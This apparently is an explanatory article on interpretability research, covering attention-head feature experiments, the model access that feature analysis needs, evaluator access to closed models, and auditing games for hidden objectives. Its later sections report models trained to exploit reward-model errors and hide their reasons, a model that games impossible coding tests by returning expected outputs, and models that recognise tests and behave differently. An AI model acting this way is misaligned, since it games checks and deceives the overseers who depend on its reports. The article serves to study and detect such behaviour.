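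Attribution pointed to a query feature that is active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. In one of these heads, this feature interacted negatively with a key feature for detecting harm. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. The query feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" features.

Steering the refusal feature negatively without restricting it to particular heads raised accuracy to 93%. Steering it negatively only in the queries of some middle-layer heads also raised accuracy to 93%. Changing the feature's effect on these queries is therefore enough to restore the answers, although the two edits may not have corrected the same questions.

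The evidence on the key side is less clear. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably help. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but this required editing more layers, starting from an earlier one. Several features may jointly detect harm, and part of the reconstruction error also interacted with the refusal feature. Anthropic presents all of these results as preliminary.

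### Is a banana yellow?

In the question about a banana's colour, concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads do so when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues proposed that a concordance head then writes features for a plausible property, which lead to "correct answer" features and the answer "Yes", while a discordance head writes features for a discordant statement, which lead to features for a false statement and the answer "No".

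For the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened a feature for red and weakened one for yellow, but only in the queries of the concordance and discordance heads. The rest of the model still received the original "yellow". The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate edit strengths. A general disturbance is unlikely to explain this result because the two groups of heads changed in opposite directions, as predicted.

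Kamath and colleagues also amplified the heads' outputs to test the later part of the explanation. Amplifying a single head was enough to change the answer, and amplifying several together strengthened the effect. This shows that the outputs can change the answer when amplified, but not that any one head decides it in normal use.

Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took stronger amplification than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, all of which have to be right, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 from the size of the answer alone. A simpler possibility is that Haiku was more confident in "No" to begin with, so changing it took stronger amplification.

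The weights support the distinction between the two kinds of head without relying on an SAE. The eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. When the query and key contain the same direction, a positive eigenvalue raises the attention score and a negative one lowers it. The heads may therefore compare many kinds of properties, but Kamath and colleagues don't know which ones, or exactly what the OV circuits read at "banana". The evidence that the same heads check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 comes from attention patterns and attribution.

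*The Validation Gap* (2025) tests similar heads, called "consistency heads", in four small open models, using arithmetic solutions that contain the same error in two places. The experiment replaces a head's attention pattern with the pattern from a solution that has the error in only one place, with random heads as a control. It also multiplies the pattern by 3.1 to 3.4, so the weights no longer sum to one, which increases the head's output. Any effect therefore combines this increase with the change in where the head attends.

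### Why the Aunt Sally edit needed so many heads

To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't editing, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. Freezing the later head's attention pattern prevents this.

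The number of edited heads is therefore a poor estimate of how many heads normally carry the name, because some of the edits may only stop other heads from taking over. Freezing the other attention patterns gives a result closer to what the chosen heads contribute when no other head adjusts its attention. Without freezing, the result also includes how the rest of the model responds to the edits.

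Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured compensation more directly in the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence about John and Mary. Removing three name mover heads lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise preserved the answer, the researchers removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads' outputs at their original values. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the rise in the backup heads' contribution, so other parts of the model may have compensated in turn.

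Their method can also find undocumented backup heads. It removes each head once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, then scores the head by how much the effect of removing it grows. In GPT-2, this score ranked a documented backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. In twelve tests on several mechanisms, however, the average rank correlation between the score and the measured compensation was only 0.12.

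Researchers disagree about whether such heads are backups. Of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues were able to test in the same circuit, seven were counterweights, which respond in proportion to the lost signal instead of switching on after an ablation. The freezing experiment in Haiku can't distinguish backups from counterweights, because it would block either kind if it acted by changing its attention.

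In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As they did so, backup heads contributed more, and other heads that had been suppressing the copied answer almost stopped doing so. When the researchers instead removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads, the backup heads hardly responded or contributed slightly less. Compensation therefore depends on which paths an edit affects, and the response to deleting a whole head may not predict the response to a path-specific edit.

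### Features chosen from the weights alone

The experiments on Haiku began with attribution on particular prompts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead searched whole SAE dictionaries for features that should direct attention, without running the model. For every head in the next layer, they calculated how well each feature as a query matched each feature as a key. They then applied softmax as if all the features in the dictionary were tokens competing for attention. They flagged a feature if it met one of these conditions in at least one head:

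- A **query specialist** gives more than 95% of its attention to just ten key features.
- A **key hub** receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten query features that attend to it most.

The "query specialist" label is not very selective, since it applies to 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. The "key hub" label applies to about 6% and 1%, respectively. The simulated competition is also unrealistic because only a small fraction of the features are active at any token.

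Liu and Deng then tested up to 100 flagged features of each kind in each layer they sampled. For each feature, they took a text on which it was especially active, removed the feature and measured attention in the head where it should matter most. As a control, they removed an unflagged feature that was active at the same token and had a direction of nearly the same length.

For query specialists, they compared the head's attention pattern before and after the removal using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For key hubs, they measured how much the average attention from later tokens to the feature's token changed. The table gives the range across layers and models.

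| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect, flagged feature | 0.010 to 0.246 | 0.0001 to 0.0029 |
| Median effect, control | 0.00004 to 0.0017 | 0.00001 to 0.0002 |
| Median ratio within pairs | 43 to 2,161 | 9 to 37 |
| Pairs where the flagged feature had more effect | 93% to 100% | 88% to 98% |

The ratios for query specialists and key hubs use different scales, so comparing them directly exaggerates how much more influential query specialists are. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in attention weights. Ratios of 43 to 2,161 therefore correspond to weight changes about 7 to 46 times as large, which is much closer to the range for key hubs.

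The absolute effects for key hubs are small, typically around a tenth of a percentage point of attention. Each figure is an average over many later tokens, often 50 to 80, so it doesn't rule out a sizeable effect on a few of them. For example, if one of 50 tokens lost 5 percentage points and the others didn't change, the average would fall by a tenth of a point. The reported values also don't include the direction of the change, so they don't show that removing a hub always reduced attention to its token.

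The control matches the length of the features' directions but not the features' strengths. An ablation removes zd, and Liu and Deng chose texts on which the flagged feature was especially strong, while the control feature only had to be active. Some of the flagged features' advantage may therefore come from larger edits. Matching the size of zd between the two features would show how much.

These tests establish effects on attention, not on behaviour. A head may attend elsewhere without changing the answer if the tokens' values have little effect on it or if other heads compensate. Liu and Deng measured effects on the output for a separate group of features, whose directions promote related tokens such as forms of "perfect". Removing one of these changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. But in the Gemma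 models, such features tended to have less influence on attention than the others, so this result doesn't show whether the query specialists and key hubs affect the output. Liu and Deng's attention tests cover more than 3,000 pairs of features but only measure effects on the next layer's attention, while Kamath and colleagues followed the effect through to the answer on only four prompts.

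## Why feature analysis needs the model's activations

Kamath and colleagues could edit features inside the attention heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku because they had access to the model itself. Anthropic's customers send text to its models and get text back. With only that access, the researchers could not have found or changed the features. They could still have run some causal experiments, but only by changing the prompt.

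### What each method reads and writes

In this table, a researcher "writes" whatever they supply or change and "reads" whatever they record.

| Method | Text | Log-probabilities | Attention weights | Activations | Gradients | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input ablation | write | read | | | | |
| Attention map | write | | read | | | |
| Linear probe | write | | | read | | |
| Training and labelling an SAE | write | | | read | | |
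| Feature ablation, activation patching | write | read | | read, write | | |
| Attribution patching | write | | | read | read | |
| Steering with a known direction | read, write | | | write | | |
| QK attribution | write | | | read | | read |
| Eigenvalues of a QK circuit | | | | | | read |

Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and compute everything else in the table. The other kinds of access don't directly include the weights, so a developer can allow some of them while keeping the weights private.

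An interface that returns only text leaves out attention weights as well as activations, though the weights can seem less internal because people often display them over the words of the prompt.

Steering needs only write access if the experimenter already has a direction, but finding one takes recorded activations.

The last method in the table doesn't need a prompt. The eigenvalues that helped separate concordance heads from discordance heads in Haiku came from the weights alone. Liu and Deng's search for features that direct attention also used no new activations, but it used SAE dictionaries already trained on activations.

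### Why outputs are not enough

An SAE learns its dictionary from a model's activations, and its encoder takes those activations as input. Even to check whether a Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on one sentence, a researcher has to run the model on that sentence and record the activations at the layer the SAE was trained on. To steer with the feature, the researcher has to change that layer's activations during the run.

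The output reveals too little for anyone to work backwards to the activation. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, derive how the two are related. Let z be the final activation at the last position, after rescaling, and let uₜ be the unembedding vector for token t. Then

log P(t) = z · uₜ − C

where C is the same for every token. If the possible answers to a question are "true" and "false", subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels C and gives the log-odds:

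ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · v, where v = u_true − u_false

The log-odds therefore depend on the activation only through its component along v. If v is (1, 0), the activations (3, 1) and (3, −5) both give log-odds of 3. A feature with direction (0, 1) could be active in the first and inactive in the second without changing the log-odds.

More log-probabilities help only a little. Twenty of them give 19 independent differences, while an activation in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, has 2,304 numbers. An outsider usually doesn't know the unembedding vectors either. Even a perfect reconstruction of the final activation z would describe only the end of the computation. Researchers often train SAEs on the middle layers, where different activations can lead to the same z.

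An SAE is fitted to one layer of one model, so its dictionary can't be used to analyze a different model. Each feature is a direction in that layer's activation space, and another model's activation space has different axes and often a different number of them. A researcher could give a closed model's answer to an open model and record the open model's features, but those would show how the open model represents the answer, not how the closed model produced it.

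Asking the closed model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem either, because the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

### Collecting three billion activations

Even with the weights, recording enough activations from a very large model is a serious engineering task. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes how it did this for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire says that training a useful SAE on a model of this size takes billions of tokens, compared with tens of millions for a smaller model.

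Goodfire recorded one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, or about half the length of English Wikipedia. After compression, the activations took up about 33 terabytes, or roughly 11 kilobytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the token's text. An explanation like those of Kamath and colleagues, who used features at every layer, would need such data for each layer.

Collecting the activations at 100 tokens per second would have taken almost a year. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs by modifying SGLang, a program for running large models quickly. Ten such machines could collect all the activations in about six hours.

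SGLang is fast partly because it merges unrelated texts into one batch, cuts long texts into chunks and divides the model among several GPUs. Goodfire therefore had to track which text and position each activation came from. It recorded the residual stream just after an MLP layer adds its output, because by then the GPUs have combined their partial results. It also ran the model only on existing texts, because a model can process many tokens of an existing text at once but has to generate new tokens one at a time.

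Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) in real time. The examples show that both methods can run on a trillion-parameter model, but they don't measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations or how specific the steering is.

### What a closed API still permits

An application programming interface (API) lets an outside program send prompts to a model that runs on the developer's servers. Through an API, an experimenter can delete part of a prompt and measure how the output changes, which is an input ablation. Chlenski and colleagues remove one sentence at a time and define the sentence's attribution as

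aᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

Testing every sentence in a prompt of N sentences takes N + 1 runs. Suppose the log-odds of "true" are 4 for the whole prompt, 1 without the second sentence and 4.5 without the third. The second sentence has an attribution of 3, so it supports "true", and the third has an attribution of −0.5, so it weakly supports "false".

Deleting a sentence is an intervention, so these attributions are causal evidence about the input. They don't show which heads or features produced the sentence's effect, and two models could have identical attributions but use different mechanisms. An attribution can also be small when deleting the sentence changes the activations a lot. It equals Δz · v, where Δz is the difference between the final activations with and without the sentence, so it is zero whenever Δz is at right angles to v.

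Input ablation shares some weaknesses with ablation inside the model. If two sentences in the prompt both state a fact the model needs, deleting only one may have little effect, just as removing one of two attention heads has little effect when either is enough. The shortened prompt may also be unlike the text the model normally receives.

Log-probabilities greatly reduce the number of samples these experiments need, but many users can't get them. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because log-probabilities weren't available for either. Without them, an experimenter has to sample many answers and count how often each one appears. With 100 samples of each version of a prompt, a fall from 95% "true" to 90% is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

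Chlenski and colleagues define black-box access to include log-probabilities, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place them in an intermediate category called grey-box access.

### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers who can't inspect the internals of a closed model often study an open one and hope the results carry over. Chlenski and colleagues call the open model a surrogate, and they measured how well it predicts other models. They used eleven models: four Qwen 2.5 models, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran the Qwen models and the smallest Llama themselves, so they could record internal data for those five. They accessed the other six, including the larger Llamas, through APIs.

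The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages, each with a true/false question. The researchers deleted one sentence or other segment of the prompt at a time, 27,516 in all. They compared pairs of models using r², the share of the variation in one model's values that can be predicted from the other's with a straight-line fit.

| What the comparison measures | Models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
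| Predictions (log-odds) | All eleven | 0.718 |
| Attributions | All eleven | 0.451 |
| Attention, averaged over heads and layers | Five open | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change, ‖Δz‖ | Five open | 0.843 |
| Alignment of that change with v | Five open | 0.201 |
| One model's attention against another's attributions | Open against all | 0.002 |

The attribution figure is well above the 0.175 the researchers got by shuffling the attributions, and well below the ceiling of at least 0.913 they estimated by repeating measurements. Deleting a sentence changes different models' activations by similar amounts, but the models differ in how far the activations move toward "true" or "false".

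Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models that agree on an answer often disagree on the reasons for it. The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 overstates this disagreement. Two accurate models both have high log-odds when the right answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", so their predictions correlate even if their confidence on individual questions is unrelated. Attributions compare a prompt with a shortened version of itself, which cancels the difference between "true" and "false" questions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison separately for each of these two groups.

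| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap disappears within each group, and the gap reverses when both models are correct. The reversal is weak evidence by itself, because selecting only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. The moderate agreement on attributions is more robust because it barely changes when the questions are split by answer.

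The study adds up the attention to all the tokens in a sentence, so longer sentences tend to score higher in every model. This may account for part of the agreement of 0.904.

The figure of 0.002 is low partly because the study compares attention weights, which are never negative, with attributions, which are positive or negative depending on which answer the sentence supports. If two sentences have attributions of 3 and −3, an ideal measure of importance would give them equal scores and so fail to predict the difference. The result therefore shows that pooled attention doesn't predict which way a sentence pushes the answer, or by how much in that direction. Attention could still be related to the size of the effect regardless of direction.

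Agreement on attributions was lower when the researchers deleted single words. In a sample of 10,000 deletions, the median r² fell to 0.168, while agreement on predictions stayed at 0.719. They also used three other benchmarks, which cover logical relations between sentences, ambiguous pronouns and reading comprehension. Across all seven settings, predictions agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons between models.

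Some surrogates are much better than these medians suggest. Attributions from two closely related Llama models with 70 billion parameters had an r² of 0.826. The researchers also tested whether Qwen 2.5-14B could identify the sentence in a passage that mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence by word overlap. On the remaining prompts, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when it would be right.

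The study covers only classification, where the answer is one of a few known tokens. It does not test open-ended writing, individual attention heads, activation patching, steering vectors or SAE features, so its results don't show whether a feature found in an open model has a counterpart in a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues suspect that such features may transfer poorly, because even SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds learn different sets of features.

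The paper describes an "access–validity inversion", in which internal signals such as attention agree between models but predict causal effects poorly, while black-box ablations measure those effects directly. This finding applies to the signals the paper tested. Removing a feature or patching an activation also tests causal effects directly, and both require access to the model's internals.

### Routes between open and closed models

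Downloading an open-weight model gives a researcher every kind of access in the first table, but the largest models need more hardware than most universities have. Remote execution avoids this problem. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a programming library and a shared service that hosts models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary Python, and the library converts it into a graph of operations that can read or change activations and gradients. The library sends the graph to the server, which runs it inside the model and returns only the results. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European cluster that works with the same tools.

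A developer could offer something similar for a closed model. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto* white-box access, meaning that auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but can't copy its parameters. In one version they describe, auditors write their tests on a mock model they can fully access, then submit them to run on the real one. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes adding hardware that protects the computation, a standard interface for internal signals and a limit on the data that leaves the system.

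Running the analysis where the model runs suits SAEs especially well. If one layer's activations for three billion tokens take up 33 terabytes, it is easier to train the SAE on the developer's servers than to send them to an evaluator. The evaluator would then need only the findings.

The alternative is for evaluators to work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. On-site work can be more flexible than an API, but it requires evaluators to work in one place.

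### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term in technical detail. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access that they believe match the code's standards, with each level including what the previous one allows.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
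|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, chains of thought, versions without safety training | Log-probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning on custom data | Activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | Detailed evaluation methods, deployment settings | Make-up of the training data, full internal reports |
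| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative methods |

Feature analysis and steering require Level 3 access. The term "grey-box" can obscure this. Charnock and colleagues include observing neuron activations in their wider list of grey-box methods, but not in Level 2, so an evaluator who reports grey-box access may have had only log-probabilities. Someone who can observe activations without changing them could train an SAE but could not test its features by ablation.

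Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could already provide Level 2 without much security risk. They reserve Level 3 for large jumps in capability, cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation, and times when privacy tools can support it reliably.

Evaluators have often had less than Level 1 access. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 before release had about a week to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had at most black-box access through an API, with safety filters off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

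### The dispute over wider access

In 2024, when outside audits of leading models relied mostly on black-box access, Casper and colleagues made the main case for giving auditors more. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so black-box testing can find failures but can't rule them out. Internal access also allows gradient-based searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were prompts found by running such searches on open models, though explanations transfer between models less well than these attacks did.

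They illustrate what interpretability could add with the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only look for examples of this. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this.

This argument is weaker in practice than in principle. A model that has just read a statement about the user's politics will probably represent it somewhere, even if only to understand the conversation. So a classifier that detects this information doesn't show that it affects the model's answers, and the same limit applies to Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe. If the classifier fails to detect the information, it may be too simple or applied to the wrong layer.

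A newer argument for internal access is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this undermines black-box evaluations of deception in particular, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Adding test prompts doesn't solve this if the model recognises those too, but internal access offers another source of evidence.

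Developers worry most about theft. According to Charnock and colleagues, log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct some of its parameters. Withholding the weights therefore doesn't fully protect the model. Casper and colleagues add that a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share, but the products of weights and activations may allow reconstruction. Developers also fear that evaluators will leak ways around safeguards, or carry knowledge to competitors whose models they also assess.

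Wider access also takes staff time and can delay a release. A model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the version that goes on sale. In 2021, Google told the European Union that input and output tests would always be a better check on performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Both groups of researchers think that familiar precautions can handle most of the security risk. These include temporary accounts, records of everything an evaluator does, confidentiality agreements and limiting access to what each task requires. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, has drawn up a matrix of access types and their risks. These arguments are plausible,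 but they rest largely on experience in other industries, where an auditor can't rebuild the product from the records.

### What developers offer now

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that they knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model. Since then, two major developers have started to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says it can't publish all the relevant information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to examine the information and publish their conclusions. The term "employee-like access"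 doesn't by itself establish whether METR's team can record or change activations.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's work is the closest to the methods described here. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz comments that this looks much like contract work, which matters if the public is to treat the results as an independent check.

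The other assessors will mostly study behaviour, training and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

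OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz also concludes that it falls short of the promise. Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be removed from reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal limits what readers can check.

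## What access to activations has added to model audits

Developers are reluctant to give outsiders access to activations, so it matters whether auditors find more with that access than by questioning the model. Most of the evidence comes from practice audits, in which researchers train a model to have a secret, give auditors different tools and see who finds it.

### An auditing game with four teams

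In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever reward models, which score answers during training in place of a person, rate highly. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide its reasons. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective.

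Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. The key step was to find out that it had learned about these errors.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Forced openings, then an SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Forced openings and keyword search | 10 |
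| 4 | API only | None | over 70 |

The three teams with the training data succeeded, and Team 4, which had only API access, failed. Team 4 lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure alone doesn't show which mattered. Team 3's success points to the data, because that team had the weights but studied the model only by questioning it. It forced answers to begin with a supposed private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes went on to mention reward models or an Oxford study that existed only in the invented documents. The team was about to search the data for these terms when a search for a made-up person's name turned up one of the documents. Team 4 could in principle have used the same forced openings and then asked about the Oxford study, which the model describes in detail.

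Team 1 succeeded in 1.5 hours using SAEs. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features, one of which was most active on the invented documents. The speed is weaker evidence for SAEs than it appears, because 1.5 hours is the time of the fastest person in a larger group. The organisers had planned a single SAE team and split it only after this researcher had succeeded.

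Marks and colleagues later found that the SAE was unnecessary. They queried a small embedding model, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, with the same sentence, and one of the invented documents came 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't have extracted hidden knowledge from it. Team 1's feature may likewise have responded only to text about AI behaving badly.

The SAE did better than semantic search on texts that did not resemble the documents. Given an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, semantic search returns more recipes, while the features active as the model writes that recipe include some for reward-model errors. Two such features were also among the 83 that were active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary chats. These results suggest that the SAE can link a behaviour to its source when the wording gives no clue.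 However, the researchers already knew the secret when they ran these tests.

The researchers also steered with each feature to see which ones affected the odd behaviours. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) summarises the result as showing that features for reward-model errors cause the model to add chocolate. The paper reports that these features had large effects, but that strengthening them made some behaviours less likely. The method picked them out reliably only when the researchers ignored the sign and steered strongly. This is evidence that the features influence the behaviours, but not that more of a feature means more of the behaviour.

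### AuditBench

Four teams are too few to compare tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an agent that can repeat an audit many times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or criticising AI regulation. They used example conversations to train some versions and documents about the behaviour to train others. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, for a total of 56 models.

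The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. The researchers tested it with chat alone and with chat plus one of 12 other tools, and ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times per model. Each run ended with up to ten guesses from the agent and counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
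| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues put chat alone at about 37%. The three best tools all work without internal access. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces the opening of its answer. All three were scaffolded, meaning that a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. Without scaffolding, they did no better than chat alone.

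The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The most effective tools were activation oracles, described below, and steering with a direction taken from prompts that draw out confessions. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model.

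SAEs did help with one behaviour. On an easy model that criticised AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The feature lists included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. The agent did even better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

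SAEs faced a harder test in the benchmark than in the auditing game. The benchmark's agent received features from 50 generic prompts, while the game's most convincing examples came from texts in which the model was already behaving oddly. The benchmark also used an existing SAE for Llama, whereas the game's SAEs were trained on data that included the incriminating documents. The benchmark may also overstate how well text completion works, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour can produce more of them. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs with such models. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

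### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

A tool can reveal a model's hidden behaviour without helping the auditing agent identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They tested for the gap by asking a language model whether a tool's output alone pointed to the right behaviour, then comparing the answer with the agent's success.

One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditing agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. The feature was a good clue, but connecting it to the cheating is much easier for someone who already knows about the cheating.

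Misleading evidence can also distract the agent from better ideas. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. The agent also made little use of plain text completion, a good tool that it never tried in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The gap affects black-box tools too, but feature lists are especially hard to use. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. The low scores for SAEs therefore partly reflect how well a small model can use such lists. A more capable agent might learn more from the same features.

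### Models that describe activations

Two newer methods give the auditor sentences instead of lists. One is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as which language a text is in. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers.

Oracles are often wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tested four of them on questions that could be answered only from the activations, and they were right 17% to 65% of the time. Current oracles also don't reliably estimate their own confidence, so an auditor can't easily tell which answers are right. Extra training on the model under investigation may not help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that could no longer detect particular concepts after such training.

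A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short English text, and the reconstructor estimates h from this text alone. Training minimises the squared distance between h and its reconstruction, much as for an SAE, but with English in place of a dictionary of features. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

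NLAs have already led researchers to a fault in training data that they could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA texts mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This suggested that some training prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not, and the researchers then found such pairs in the training data.

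#### A second attempt at the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the auditing game with an agent, this time using an SAE and an NLA that had not been trained on the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent, without access to the target's training data, found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The SAE yielded features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the errors of reward models in general.

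This is the clearest evidence from these audits that internal access can uncover something that questioning misses, because the training data no longer reveals the answer. The success rate was still low and depended on reading the right layer. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it.

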